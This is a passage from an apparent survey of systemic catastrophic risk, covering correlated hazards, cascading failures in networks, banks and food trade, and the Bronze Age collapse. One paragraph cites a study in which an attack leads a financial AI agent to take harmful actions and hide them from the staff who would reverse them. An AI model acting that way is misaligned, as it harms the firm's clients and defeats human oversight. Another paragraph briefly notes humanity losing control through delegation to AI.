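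Martin and Pindyck show that it can be a mistake to prevent every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend. In one of their examples, a society faces three catastrophes, and if it could prevent only one, the first would be much the best choice. Preventing all three would be better still, but the best policy is to prevent the other two and live with the first. Evaluating projects one at a time still works for small ones, such as a dam, that have almost no effect on a society's total consumption.

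### Combinations and shared weaknesses

Eight hazards can occur in 247 combinations of two or more. Most of these matter very little if the hazards are independent. If each has a 1 percent chance of occurring in a given decade, two or more occur in about one decade in 370, and three or more in about one in 18,500. An analyst could then study the 28 pairs and ignore the rest. This is no longer safe if some hazards trigger others, or if the effects last so long that those of hazards many years apart overlap.

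Arnscheidt and colleagues give an example of a danger that depends entirely on a combination of events. Governments may one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a war suddenly stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly. Someone who assessed only war would miss this danger by assuming that the climate stayed the same, and someone who assessed only the spraying might miss it by assuming that the spraying continued. Arnscheidt and colleagues call this latent risk, which is dormant under one set of conditions and active under another.

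People's responses to one hazard can also create a second. When food prices jump, some governments restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further. But interactions can also reduce risk. According to *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), economies were less fragile to epidemics after the Great Plague because they had learned to budget for quarantines. If one hazard prepares people for the next, adding separate estimates can overstate the total risk.

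A different problem arises when several hazards cause harm through the same weakness. A nuclear war that cooled the climate, a crop disease and a breakdown in trade would all kill mainly through hunger. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that the world's food increasingly comes from a few staple grains, companies and countries. Suppose three such hazards each have a 1 percent chance of occurring. Each would lead to catastrophe 1 percent of the time if the world could replace lost harvests quickly, and 10 percent of the time if it could not. The total risk is then either 0.03 or 0.3 percent, depending on that one fact about the food supply.

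An analyst who got that fact wrong would get all three estimates wrong in the same direction. If the analyst gave each estimate its own margin of error and expected the errors to cancel out, they would be too confident in the total. They would also undervalue a larger grain reserve, because it would appear as a small improvement in three separate assessments. And if the first hazard emptied the reserve, the next would strike a world without one, which none of the separate assessments had considered.

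### Hazards that the system produces

For endogenous hazards such as nuclear war, P(H) depends on the state of the system, which also determines P(C | H). Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying hazards are endogenous.

Suppose that half of all decades are calm and half are tense. In a calm decade, the chance of a major war is 2 percent, and the chance that such a war would cause a global catastrophe is 1 percent. In a tense decade, the figures are 18 and 19 percent, because governments have stopped cooperating and trade has shrunk. The average chance of war is 10 percent, and so is the average chance that a war would cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of 1 percent per decade. The true figure is 1.7 percent, because war is more likely in the decades when it is also more likely to cause a catastrophe.

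Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for the tendency of a customer's debt to grow as the customer becomes less able to pay. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that act for financial firms. A single attack can increase an agent's chance of taking harmful actions, hide those actions from the staff who would reverse them, and give the agent access to more systems. In the paper's worked example, the expected loss is 2.1 times the figure obtained by multiplying the separate averages. Attacks trigger 3 percent of all episodes but 98 percent of the worst 1 percent.

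### Thresholds and slow damage

Many systems absorb losses up to a point and then fail. Suppose the world's reserves can cover a 20 percent loss of food, and each of four independent hazards would destroy 8 percent of the supply. No one or two of these hazards can cause a shortage, so an analyst who assesses them one at a time correctly gives each a risk of zero, and the sum is also zero. But any three together would destroy 24 percent of the supply. If each hazard has a 0.1 probability of occurring, the probability that at least three occur is 0.0037. Networks can also have thresholds beyond which a local failure spreads widely.

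Some damage has no triggering event. If erosion cut the yield of the world's farmland by 1 percent a year, the yield would be 26 percent lower after thirty years. The usual sum could include erosion as a hazard with a probability of 1, but P(C | H) for erosion would then depend on every other hazard on the list, because erosion would mostly cause catastrophe by leaving less food to spare when another hazard struck. Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that their own framework, in which a hazard strikes a vulnerable system, has trouble with slow-moving hazards and with hazards that trigger one another.

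The same gap appears in a formula from Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They define three permanent losses, which are human extinction, a collapse that people can never reverse, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. If E is any of these and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

The last term covers permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a society that hands more and more decisions to AI systems until it has no realistic way to take them back, perhaps while everyone remains well fed. They give no numbers for any of the terms. But an analyst who counts only catastrophes assumes that the last term is zero, and that assumption needs an argument.

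### Additive loss and joint loss

The same paper, dated October 2026, separates two calculations that critics of hazard-by-hazard assessment often run together. The first adds up losses. If L₁ to Lₙ are the losses in different areas, such as health, food and power, measured in the same units and without counting anything twice, then

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

E[L] is the expected loss, the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities. This equation holds whether or not the losses are independent. For example, ten parts that each fail on average once in ten years will together produce an average of one failure a year, even if their failures are linked.

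The other calculation works out the loss from everything at once:

R = E[g(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ; D)]

X₁ to Xₙ are the disturbances in the n areas, and D describes how the areas depend on one another and how people respond. The function g turns a complete set of disturbances into a total loss. The average runs over the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of disturbances.

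Suppose hazards A and B each have a probability of 0.1, and each would kill a million people if it occurred alone. The probability that both occur is 0.04. If they kill two million when they coincide, the expected loss is 200,000 deaths, which is the sum of the separate estimates. If they kill ten million when they coincide, because the first has overwhelmed the hospitals, the expected loss is 520,000. Adding would still work if the analyst divided the extra eight million deaths between the estimates for A and B, but that requires already knowing what happens when both occur.

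Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that systemic risk can equal the sum of its parts. Isolated assessments go wrong when they miss shared causes, overlapping consequences, failures of safeguards that protect several areas, or losses that change when something else also goes wrong. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the common saying that the whole is more than the sum of its parts.

Two hazards with the same expected loss can have very different probabilities of causing a catastrophe. In a country of 100 million people, car crashes might kill about 1,000 people every year, while a disease kills nobody in most years and a million people once in a thousand years. Both kill an average of 1,000 people a year, so each person's average yearly risk of death is one in 100,000 from either. But the chance of a million deaths in one year is one in a thousand from the disease and practically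 zero from car crashes.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo made this point during the Covid-19 pandemic. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his co-authors had calculated that, for people under 65 in most of the hard-hit places they studied, the daily risk of dying of the virus was about the same as from driving 13 to 101 miles a day. Taleb and his co-authors disputed the figure, but mainly argued that it would not matter even if it were right. Car crashes are not contagious, so if a thousand more people than usual die, the cause is almost certainly the virus.

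### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Scientists routinely study parts of complex systems in isolation, often with good results. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains why. Simon observed that many complex systems consist of subsystems whose parts interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the parts of other subsystems. He called such systems nearly decomposable.

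His example is a building with perfect outside insulation. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, all the cubicles in a room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

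Simon concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. One thermometer in each room is therefore enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change over the long run. Suppose two rooms start 20 degrees apart and the gap closes by 1 percent an hour. After five hours they are still 19 degrees apart, and someone studying the first room could ignore the second. After ten days the gap is less than 2 degrees, and the second room's temperature has largely determined the first's.

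Simon also thought that systems of this kind should be common, and illustrated the reason with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and both have to stop work whenever the telephone rings. One builds stable units of ten parts, then joins these into larger units, so he loses only a few minutes' work at each interruption. The other has to start again each time. Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, the second watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long to finish a watch (an exact calculation gives about two thousand). He argued that evolution should likewise favour systems built from units that hold together by themselves.

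Simon saw the same structure in the economy of his time. The price of a commodity depended mainly on the prices of a few others and on broad measures such as the average price level. But he made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy. Such a part can carry a disturbance between industries that have few direct dealings with each other.

If the global system is nearly decomposable, specialists can study a hazard's immediate effects separately. A seismologist can estimate how many buildings an earthquake will destroy in its first minute without considering grain prices. Estimates of global catastrophic risk, however, usually cover decades or a century, and most of the deaths would be long-run effects, caused by famine, conflict or the loss of services in the months and years after the hazard struck. Simon's argument would then justify separate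 models only if they exchanged a few totals with one another, such as world food stocks or the price of fuel.

The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that Simon's 1962 article left out non-linearity. In a non-linear system, a small difference at the start can lead to a large difference later, which casts doubt on whether anyone can separate the influences of connected subsystems. In Simon's example of a building, heat moves through the walls in proportion to the difference in temperature, so a weak connection always has a weak effect. But if one room gets hot enough to catch fire, the fire may burn through the wall, and the wall's normal insulation no longer predicts how much heat will cross it.

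### Testing whether global systems are separable

Researchers could begin to test whether the global system is nearly decomposable by comparing how strongly the parts of the world interact with each other and how strongly people interact within each part. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that the yearly number of airline passengers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019, and that the international food trade has also grown substantially in recent decades. These trends suggest that the parts are becoming less separate. But the same connections allow a country with a bad harvest to buy food elsewhere, so they reduce the danger from small shocks while increasing the danger from large ones.

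The speed of transmission matters as much as its strength. The rooms in Simon's building are separable over a period of hours because heat takes days to pass between them. Similarly, a global system is separable if people can contain or repair a failure in one part before it reaches another. The continental grid was separable in April 2025, when the lines to France disconnected within seconds and the blackout stayed in Spain and Portugal. In September 2008, investors spread the trouble from one money market fund to many others within days, so the funds were not separable.

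Researchers could also test whether a few aggregate figures, such as world grain stocks and the price of oil, are enough to predict how a shock in one region will affect another. If they are, researchers don't need to track the details within each region. If the outcome depends on which company or port failed, or on which bank owed money to which, the system is not nearly decomposable at that level. Furfine, for example, needed records of individual loans to simulate chains of bank failures.

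Whether weak connections stay weak under stress is the hardest thing to test. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that data from quiet years can mislead. Economists called the decades before 2008 the "great moderation" because the economy was so stable, but financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another during that time. Taleb and his co-authors distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads. The total of many independent local harms is fairly predictable and no single event dominates it, whereas one event that spreads can do more harm than all the others combined. They believe analysts can often tell which kind of harm they face by examining a system's connections, even if they cannot predict any particular event.

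This makes the test easier to apply, but it shows only whether harm could spread. Almost any failure could spread a little way through a connected world, so an official with a limited budget needs to know how far and how often harm would spread.

Simon allowed that nearly decomposable systems may seem common because they are the ones people can understand. He warned that important systems without this structure might "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". The global system could be one of them, even if research on its separate parts has long been successful.

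### Joint models and other divisions

The two-hazard example shows that assessing hazards in isolation and adding up the results can give the wrong total. Analysts can still divide the risk to the whole into parts, as long as the parts don't overlap. The correct answer of 0.0212 came from dividing the possibilities into four cases: neither hazard, A alone, B alone, and both. No catastrophe can fall into two of these cases, so their risks add up exactly.

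Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose studying all hazards together and judging each action by how much it reduces the total probability of global catastrophe per unit of cost. For simplicity, they treat all catastrophes as equally severe, though they acknowledge that this ignores important differences.

In the example, removing hazard A lowers the total probability of catastrophe by 0.0205, although assessing A in isolation gives a reduction of only 0.001. Removing B lowers the total by 0.0202 if A remains, but by less than 0.0007 if A is already gone. A planner therefore has to compare whole packages of measures, since the value of each measure depends on which others go ahead.

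A joint model of this kind needs more information than separate estimates do. Eight hazards give 256 possible combinations, including the one in which nothing happens, and there are few or no historical examples of most of them. Analysts can leave out combinations that are very unlikely, but they have to guess how likely some others are. They can also divide catastrophes differently, for instance by which vital system fails or by how the harm spreads. The risks in any such division add up correctly if each catastrophe belongs to exactly one category.

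## Simulations of failures that spread

There are few historical examples of a whole system breaking down and none of a worldwide collapse, so researchers simulate breakdowns in artificial systems. They choose the parts, a rule for when one part's failure makes another fail, and a first failure. Then they run the simulation, often thousands of times, and measure how much of the system still works. Most of these systems are networks, which consist of nodes, such as power stations, banks or countries, and links between them, such as power lines, loans or grain shipments.

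### Two networks that depend on each other

The simplest case is a single network with links placed at random, averaging k links per node. Researchers treat a node as working if it belongs to the giant cluster, a connected group that holds a sizeable share of all the nodes. If a fraction p of the nodes survives an initial failure, each survivor has pk surviving neighbours on average. A giant cluster exists when pk is greater than 1, because the trail of links leading out from a node can keep branching. Below that value, the trail soon ends. The network therefore keeps a giant cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive. With an average of four links per node, it can lose nearly three-quarters of its nodes. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, note that the giant cluster of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing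 as the surviving fraction falls to 1/k.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out what happens when two such networks depend on each other. Network A might consist of power stations and network B of the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, which needs electricity from that station. A node stops working if its partner stops or if it loses its connection to the giant cluster of its own network.

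If both networks have four links per node and 40 percent of A's nodes fail at random, their partners in B stop too, leaving 60 percent of each network. Some of A's survivors are now cut off from its giant cluster and stop, leaving 53 percent. Their partners in B stop, which cuts off more of B's nodes and leaves 43 percent. Those nodes' partners in A then stop, and the damage goes back and forth. The next rounds leave 39, 36, 34, 33, 31 and 30 percent, with losses slowing to a point or two per round. The losses then grow again, and the following rounds leave 28, 27, 25, 22, 18, 11 and 0 percent.

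If 38 percent of network A's nodes had failed at the start instead of 40 percent, the cascade would have stopped with 37 percent of each network still working. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that two coupled random networks collapse unless about 2.4554/k of the nodes in the network hit first survive the initial failure, where k is the average number of links per node. With an average of four links, that is 61 percent, compared with 25 percent for a single network.

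| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The collapse of the coupled networks is abrupt because a small working cluster cannot sustain itself. Let s be the share of nodes that still work at the end. A node has at least one link to a working node with probability 1 − e^(−ks), so in a single network

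s = p(1 − e^(−ks))

In the coupled networks, a node needs such a link and its partner needs one too, so the probability is squared:

s = p(1 − e^(−ks))²

When s is small, 1 − e^(−ks) is close to ks. The right-hand side of the first equation is then about pks, so a tiny cluster can survive if pk is only just above 1. That of the second is about pk²s², which is far smaller than s. With four links per node and 60 percent surviving, a cluster of 1 percent of the nodes could support only about 0.1 percent. The smallest cluster that can sustain itself at the threshold contains 1.2564/k of the nodes, or 31 percent in this example. Below the threshold, the only solution is zero.

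Coupling also removes an advantage of networks with hubs, which are nodes with many links. A single network with hubs withstands random failures well because few of them hit a hub. But a hub in network A may depend on a poorly connected node in network B and fail if that node fails. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, coupled networks are more fragile when the links are spread more unequally among nodes.

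Some nodes don't depend on a partner, such as computers with emergency power. Havlin and colleagues report simulations in which the collapse was abrupt when 80 percent of nodes depended on a partner, but smooth again when only 10 percent did. Backup supplies can therefore both reduce the damage and make a sudden failure gradual, which leaves people time to respond.

Havlin and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. On a map of the Italian grid, one power station fails and four communication servers lose power. Three more servers are then cut off, the stations that depend on them shut down, and the failure spreads to more than half of the system. They assume that each server depends on the nearest power station, so the example shows how a blackout could spread this way but doesn't establish that the 2003 blackout did.

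### Simulations with the physics of electricity

In the abstract model, failure passes only between neighbours and partners, but when a power line fails, the current moves to other paths at once, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, included this rerouting in a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. They coupled the grid to a communication network, removed 5 percent of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link.

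Korkali and colleagues tried three versions of their simulation. In the first, the communication equipment had reliable batteries and kept working without the grid. In the second, a communication node was more likely to fail the more power its area had lost. In both, more coupling made the grid safer, because the control centre could see which lines were overloaded and reduce supply or demand before they failed. In the third, generators and customers dropped out as soon as their communication node failed, and more coupling made the grid less safe. When they applied the abstract rules of Buldyrev's model to the same networks, coupling only did harm.

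They consider the third version unrealistic because engineers design grids to prevent it. The Browns Ferry fire is a reason not to dismiss that version, because builders there broke the rules for keeping redundant cables apart.

The Polish grid also shows why the formula can't be used to find a real grid's breaking point. It has about 2.4 links per node, so 2.4554/k is slightly above 1, which means two random networks this sparse would collapse under Buldyrev's rules without any initial failure.

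One defence of abstract models is that some large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale detail. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, give the example of sound, which travels in much the same way through all materials. Korkali and colleagues' results partly support this defence. Their abstract and physical models ranked five network shapes almost identically, with lattices and the power grid weakest and the network with hubs strongest. But the models disagreed about whether coupling networks helps. The abstract model shows that coupled networks can collapse suddenly, but engineers need to know what the links in a particular system do before they can tell whether adding more would be dangerous.

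### Links that absorb shocks and links that carry them

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use the example of a hundred ladders tied together to show how links can both protect and endanger a system. If the ladders are not tied together and each has a one in ten chance of falling, the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10^100. That is about 10^20 times less likely than picking one particular atom at random from the known universe.

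Tying the ladders together makes a joint fall far more likely, and also makes the danger harder to see. If each ladder has a one in ten chance of falling in a year, loose ladders produce about ten falls a year. If tied ladders all fall together once in a thousand years on average, an inspector with fifty years of records has a 95 percent chance of finding no falls. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam warn that interdependence can damp small fluctuations, which makes a system look more stable, while increasing the probability of catastrophic failure. They add that after a crisis, people tend to block the particular chain of events that led to it and leave the underlying instability alone.

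The rope may still be a good idea, because the tied ladders average one fall every ten years, a hundred times fewer than the loose ones. It does more harm than good only if a hundred simultaneous falls are more than a hundred times as bad as a hundred separate ones. That is unlikely for ladders, but it could be true of banks or harvests, where the survivors of a small failure help the victims but a total failure leaves nobody able to help.

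#### Banks with few links and banks with many

In *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008), the economists Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia simulated this trade-off for 1,000 banks that lend to one another at random. Each bank has lent 20 percent of its assets to other banks, split equally among its borrowers, and has capital worth 4 percent of its assets. One bank fails, its lenders lose everything they lent it, and any lender whose loss exceeds its capital fails too.

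A bank with four borrowers has lent 5 percent of its assets to each, so one default ruins it. A bank with eight borrowers has lent 2.5 percent to each, so it survives one default but not two. In general, a bank fails if more than a fifth of its borrowers default.

Gai and Kapadia ran the simulation 1,000 times for each average number of links and counted as crises the runs in which more than 5 percent of the banks failed. With very few links, a failure could not spread. With three or four, crises occurred in about 80 percent of runs. With more than eight, they occurred in at most five runs out of 1,000, but every bank failed in each of them. Most banks in a dense network can survive one default, but if failures do spread, a typical bank soon has several failed borrowers. Gai and Kapadia called such systems "robust-yet-fragile".

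A supervisor who tested a dense network by simulating the failure of 100 randomly chosen banks would probably see no crisis. Even if crises occurred in five runs out of 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 100 tests would be about 61 percent. The average number of failures would also look reassuring, because it is low when catastrophes are rare. The 2010 version of *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) suggests why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have reassured anyone.

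The safety of a dense network also depends on capital. If a recession reduced every bank's capital from 4 to 3 percent, a bank with six borrowers could no longer survive a single default. A macroshock can therefore make a later chain of failures possible even if most banks survive the shock itself.

In Gai and Kapadia's model, all banks are the same size and never change whom they lend to. Gai and Kapadia defend the fixed network by arguing that contagion moves too fast for banks to react, but much of the damage in 2008 came from investors who did react, by withdrawing money. Real banking networks are also more unequal. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of such models, reports that a network in which a few banks have very many links is more stable when a random bank fails, but more fragile when one of the most connected banks does. The most connected banks may also be better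 protected. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, a Bank of England working paper, found that a network built around a core of banks is prone to contagion, but that extra capital at the core banks reduces the danger in the real network.

#### Small shocks and large shocks

Gai and Kapadia varied the number of links, whereas *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) focused on the size of the shock. It compared a ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other, with a complete network, in which every bank borrows equally from all the others. Each bank must pay its depositors and other outside creditors first, so any shortfall falls first on the banks that lent to it.

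Suppose ten banks each have $1 billion to spare, and one of them loses $8 billion, leaving it $7 billion short. In the complete network, the other nine lose about $0.78 billion each and survive. In the ring, the next bank takes the whole $7 billion loss, fails, and passes on $6 billion. The loss shrinks by $1 billion at each step, so seven banks fail, including the first, before the eighth absorbs the last $1 billion.

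If the loss is $12 billion, the first bank is $11 billion short. In the complete network, the other nine banks lose more than they have to spare, so all ten fail. All ten also fail in the ring. With a loss this large, the best arrangement is one that keeps some banks apart.

| Arrangement of ten banks | Banks that fail after an $8 billion loss | Banks that fail after a $12 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
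| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank linked to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, if the banks owe one another enough, the switch comes when the loss equals the spare money of all the banks together, which is $10 billion here. For smaller losses, the complete network is the safest. For larger losses, the complete network and the ring are equally bad, and groups of banks with only very weak links between them do better than either.

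Separating the banks into groups protects some of them by shifting losses to depositors and other outside creditors. When all ten banks are linked and one loses $12 billion, together they absorb $10 billion and outside creditors lose $2 billion. When the banks are in two groups, the affected group absorbs only $5 billion and its outside creditors lose $7 billion. Fewer banks fail, but an official who cared more about depositors than about banks might prefer the linked system.

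The result also depends on how debt works. A lender receives no more than it is owed, however well the borrower does, but can lose everything if the borrower fails, so gains elsewhere do not cancel losses. In related models of firms that supply one another, effects pass along in proportion to their size, as heat does in Simon's building. Acemoglu and colleagues found that in these models a ring is as stable as any other regular network.

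### Food trade after a lost harvest

Trade links countries much as loans link banks. About a quarter of agricultural production is exported, according to slides by the economist Schiavo published by SITES (2026). Trade lets a country feed more people than its own land could and spreads the risk of a bad harvest, but it also exposes each country to harvest failures elsewhere. Schiavo's simulation covers maize, rice and wheat, which supply more than half of the world's calories, in a network of about 150 countries. Its two scenarios are an American harvest failure like the Dust Bowl of the 1930s and a worldwide shock to food production.

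Such models need a rule for what a country does when its harvest fails. In *Conditional effects of cross-product substitution on systemic risk in multilayer food trade* (2026), a country first uses its reserves of the missing crop, then switches to other crops. Next, it cuts exports and buys more imports, in proportion to its existing trade with each partner. People eat less only if a shortage remains.

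For example, a country that loses 30 million tonnes of wheat might take 10 million from its reserves and replace 5 million with maize. It could cover the other 15 million through trade, but its partners would then be 15 million tonnes short. They would use their own reserves and substitutes, then pass on the rest of the shortage in the same way. In this model, trade only moves the shortage until it reaches countries with reserves or substitutes, or countries whose only option is to eat less.

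Simulated losses depend heavily on assumptions about adaptation. In *Shock propagation from the Russia-Ukraine conflict on international multilayer food production network* (2022), a fixed share of a Ukrainian crop disappears at each step, while trade routes and production methods stay as they were in 2013. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) uses a similar network of 123 products but lets countries that run short adjust their trade and production, following rules derived from past events. With these adjustments, total wheat losses after the Ukrainian shock were much lower, and almost every affected country had more wheat than in the fixed network. The fixed network is best understood as estimating the damage in the first months, before countries have found new suppliers.

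The 2024 study also combined the loss of Ukrainian wheat with a loss of Indian rice. Across the whole network, the two together did more damage than the sum of what each did alone. The excess was statistically significant but small, so this simulation gives only weak support to the idea that food crises greatly worsen one another.

Rules based on past events may also fail in larger ones. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) covers harvests from 1961 to 2023. In a typical country's worst year, crop production fell by about 30 percent, usually because of drought, but worldwide falls of more than 5 percent were rare, so in almost all of these crises somebody still had grain to sell. A rule for finding another supplier would be of little use if every supplier lost its harvest in the same year.

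In simulations of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, most countries lost at least half of their food imports, mainly because dimmer sunlight severely reduced harvests in the main exporting countries. The loss of imports depended on where harvests failed as well as on how much food the world lost.

### Harvests without industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) simulated a different catastrophe, the worldwide loss of the electrical infrastructure that modern farming depends on. They suggest that solar storms, nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, pandemics or cyberattacks could cause it. Without electricity, factories would stop making fertilisers and pesticides, and farmers would run out of fuel for their machines. The researchers used a statistical model to predict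 maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields without these supplies.

| Period | Supplies available to farmers | Fall in yield, depending on the crop |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Rationed stocks of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel | 15–37% |
| After stocks run out | None | 35–48% |

Yields fell by up to 75 percent in parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia. Most African countries lost less, presumably because many of their farmers use few industrial supplies. Regions that produce large surpluses today would therefore lose the most, and countries that depend on imports could suffer even if their own harvests held up. In the simulations, the infrastructure loss disrupted trade less than soot that reduced worldwide yields by a similar amount, because the damage was spread more evenly. Most countries still lost a quarter to a half of their food imports.

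Even the smallest fall in the table is three times the 5 percent that Jehn and colleagues found to be rare, and the record contains nothing to check the larger ones against. This kind of statistical model is fitted to differences between today's farms. A farm that now uses little fertiliser may have a farmer who knows how to work without it, crop varieties that suit poor soil, and animals to pull a plough. An Iowa farm that suddenly lost its fertiliser and diesel would have none of these, so it might do worse than the model predicts. It might also do better after a few years, as people bred animals, changed crops and moved back to the land.

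Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that they need better data on how food production, trade and the wider economy would react. Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* quotes a critic who points out that farm households respond to economic incentives, so their behaviour would change as prices rose. Other reactions could make the famine worse. For example, hungry workers might not repair the grid, which would prolong the famine. The simulation leaves out such feedback loops because it starts with the infrastructure already lost and calculates one consequence.

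It also doesn't show how likely the loss is. In the notation of the usual sum, simulations help estimate P(C | H), the probability of catastrophe given the hazard, but P(H) has to come from records of solar storms or judgements about war. Estimating P(C | H) also requires predicting how governments would share out the remaining food, because a 40 percent fall in yields could kill very different numbers of people depending on what they did. Schweitzer believes formal models cannot capture some of the ways people misjudge crises. People overestimate their control over events, and when they hear one another's estimates, they can agree on a wrong answer. A government that expected the power back within weeks might feed cattle the grain that its people would need by the following spring.

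## Case studies of past collapses and recent crises

Historical cases record some of what governments and ordinary people did when several things went wrong at once, whereas a simulation has to assume how they would react. But nobody can rerun history with one of the shocks removed, so a case usually gives better evidence of what happened than of why. Researchers on systemic risk have studied cases from the end of the Late Bronze Age, about 3,200 years ago, to the food crisis of 2022.

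### The end of the Late Bronze Age

In the 13th century BC, the kingdoms and empires around the eastern Mediterranean traded, intermarried, exchanged letters and fought one another. They included Egypt, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey, the Mycenaean palaces of Greece, Assyria, Babylonia and the trading cities of Cyprus and Canaan. Archaeological remains and inscriptions document or imply at least 175 exchanges among 28 states. Bronze requires copper, which came largely from Cyprus, and tin, which came from Turkey or Central Asia. Some states also imported grain and dried fish.

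Within a few decades of 1200 BC, most of this order was gone. The Mycenaean palaces and the Hittite empire had fallen, and Ugarit, a wealthy port in northern Syria, lay in ruins. The Greeks stopped writing. ACOUP's *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction* (2026), a history blog post, ranks the collapse as worse than the fall of the western Roman Empire, although less complete than people once thought.

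Historians have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | Lake sediments and cave deposits from Italy to Iran suggest a drought of 150 to 300 years | Its effects varied greatly from place to place |
| Famine | Letters from Ugarit and the Hittite capital plead for grain | The letters come from a few archives |
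| Invasion and migration | Egyptian records describe attacks by "Sea Peoples" in 1207 and 1177 BC | Some migrants settled peacefully |
| Earthquakes | Sites from Mycenae to Troy show damage from a period of about fifty years | It is hard to match earthquakes to the fall of particular states |
| Rebellion | Historians suspect uprisings at Mycenae and at Hazor in Canaan | No text confirms them |
| Epidemic | None so far | Epidemics often leave little trace |

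These causes were probably connected. Drought reduced harvests and pushed people to move, and some of the migrants turned to raiding. Trade would have helped a city through an ordinary bad harvest, and a king of Ugarit asked the pharaoh for grain. But drought across much of the region left fewer states with a surplus, and raiders could use the same sea routes as merchants. When a city fell, its neighbours lost its trade and had less grain, metal and revenue. Its displaced workers and soldiers may also have joined the raiders. The trade links that had absorbed small shocks would then have spread a large one, as in the simulations of dense networks.

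*Are civilizations destined to collapse?* models the region's links as a network and finds that the simulated loss of some pairs of nodes led to cascading failure. This makes a cascade plausible, but historians would need to know the order in which the cities fell to show that one occurred.

Archaeologists do not know the order in which the cities of the Late Bronze Age fell. Ugarit probably fell around 1185 BC and Troy around 1180, but both dates are estimates. Megiddo, in Canaan, has dozens of radiocarbon dates for the relevant layers, and archaeologists still disagree about whether the city was destroyed in 1177 BC, in 1130 or later. If the fall of one city brought down another within five years, dates this imprecise could not show which fell first. Some cities also declined gradually. The Hittite royal family seems to have left its capital well before the final destruction, and people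 may have lived on at Tiryns in Greece for decades after its elite had gone. The evidence that the hazards were linked is therefore much stronger than the evidence that cities fell in any particular sequence, each bringing down the next.

Scholars also disagree about how much the climate mattered. Molloy, who studied European societies around 1200 BC, argues that their long-term social and political development was the main influence on when and how they changed. In his account, the climate worsened breakdowns that had already begun and made recovery harder, whereas others think drought set off the whole sequence. According to the forum post *The end of the Bronze Age*, the archaeologists Bernard Knapp and Sturt Manning dismissed an influential 2014 account by the archaeologist Eric Cline.

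Several states survived. Egypt split among rival rulers but kept its pharaohs, its administration and its writing. Assyria held out for a time, weakened for almost two centuries, and returned in the ninth century BC as a conquering empire. The Phoenician cities, on the coast of what is now Lebanon, took over trade that Ugarit had lost. Small states such as Carchemish carried on parts of Hittite rule. In *Resilience and Rebirth*, Cline (2024) rejects the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's claim that ancient states never collapse completely. He gives the Mycenaeans and Hittites as counterexamples, but accepts that traces of both remained.

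This dispute is partly about which system is meant. The network of states broke down, but Egypt, one of its components, did not. Most of the evidence also comes from palaces and cities, while most people lived in the countryside and left few records. Nobody can therefore say whether this was a societal collapse in the sense that most people lost their means of subsistence.

### Synchronous failure

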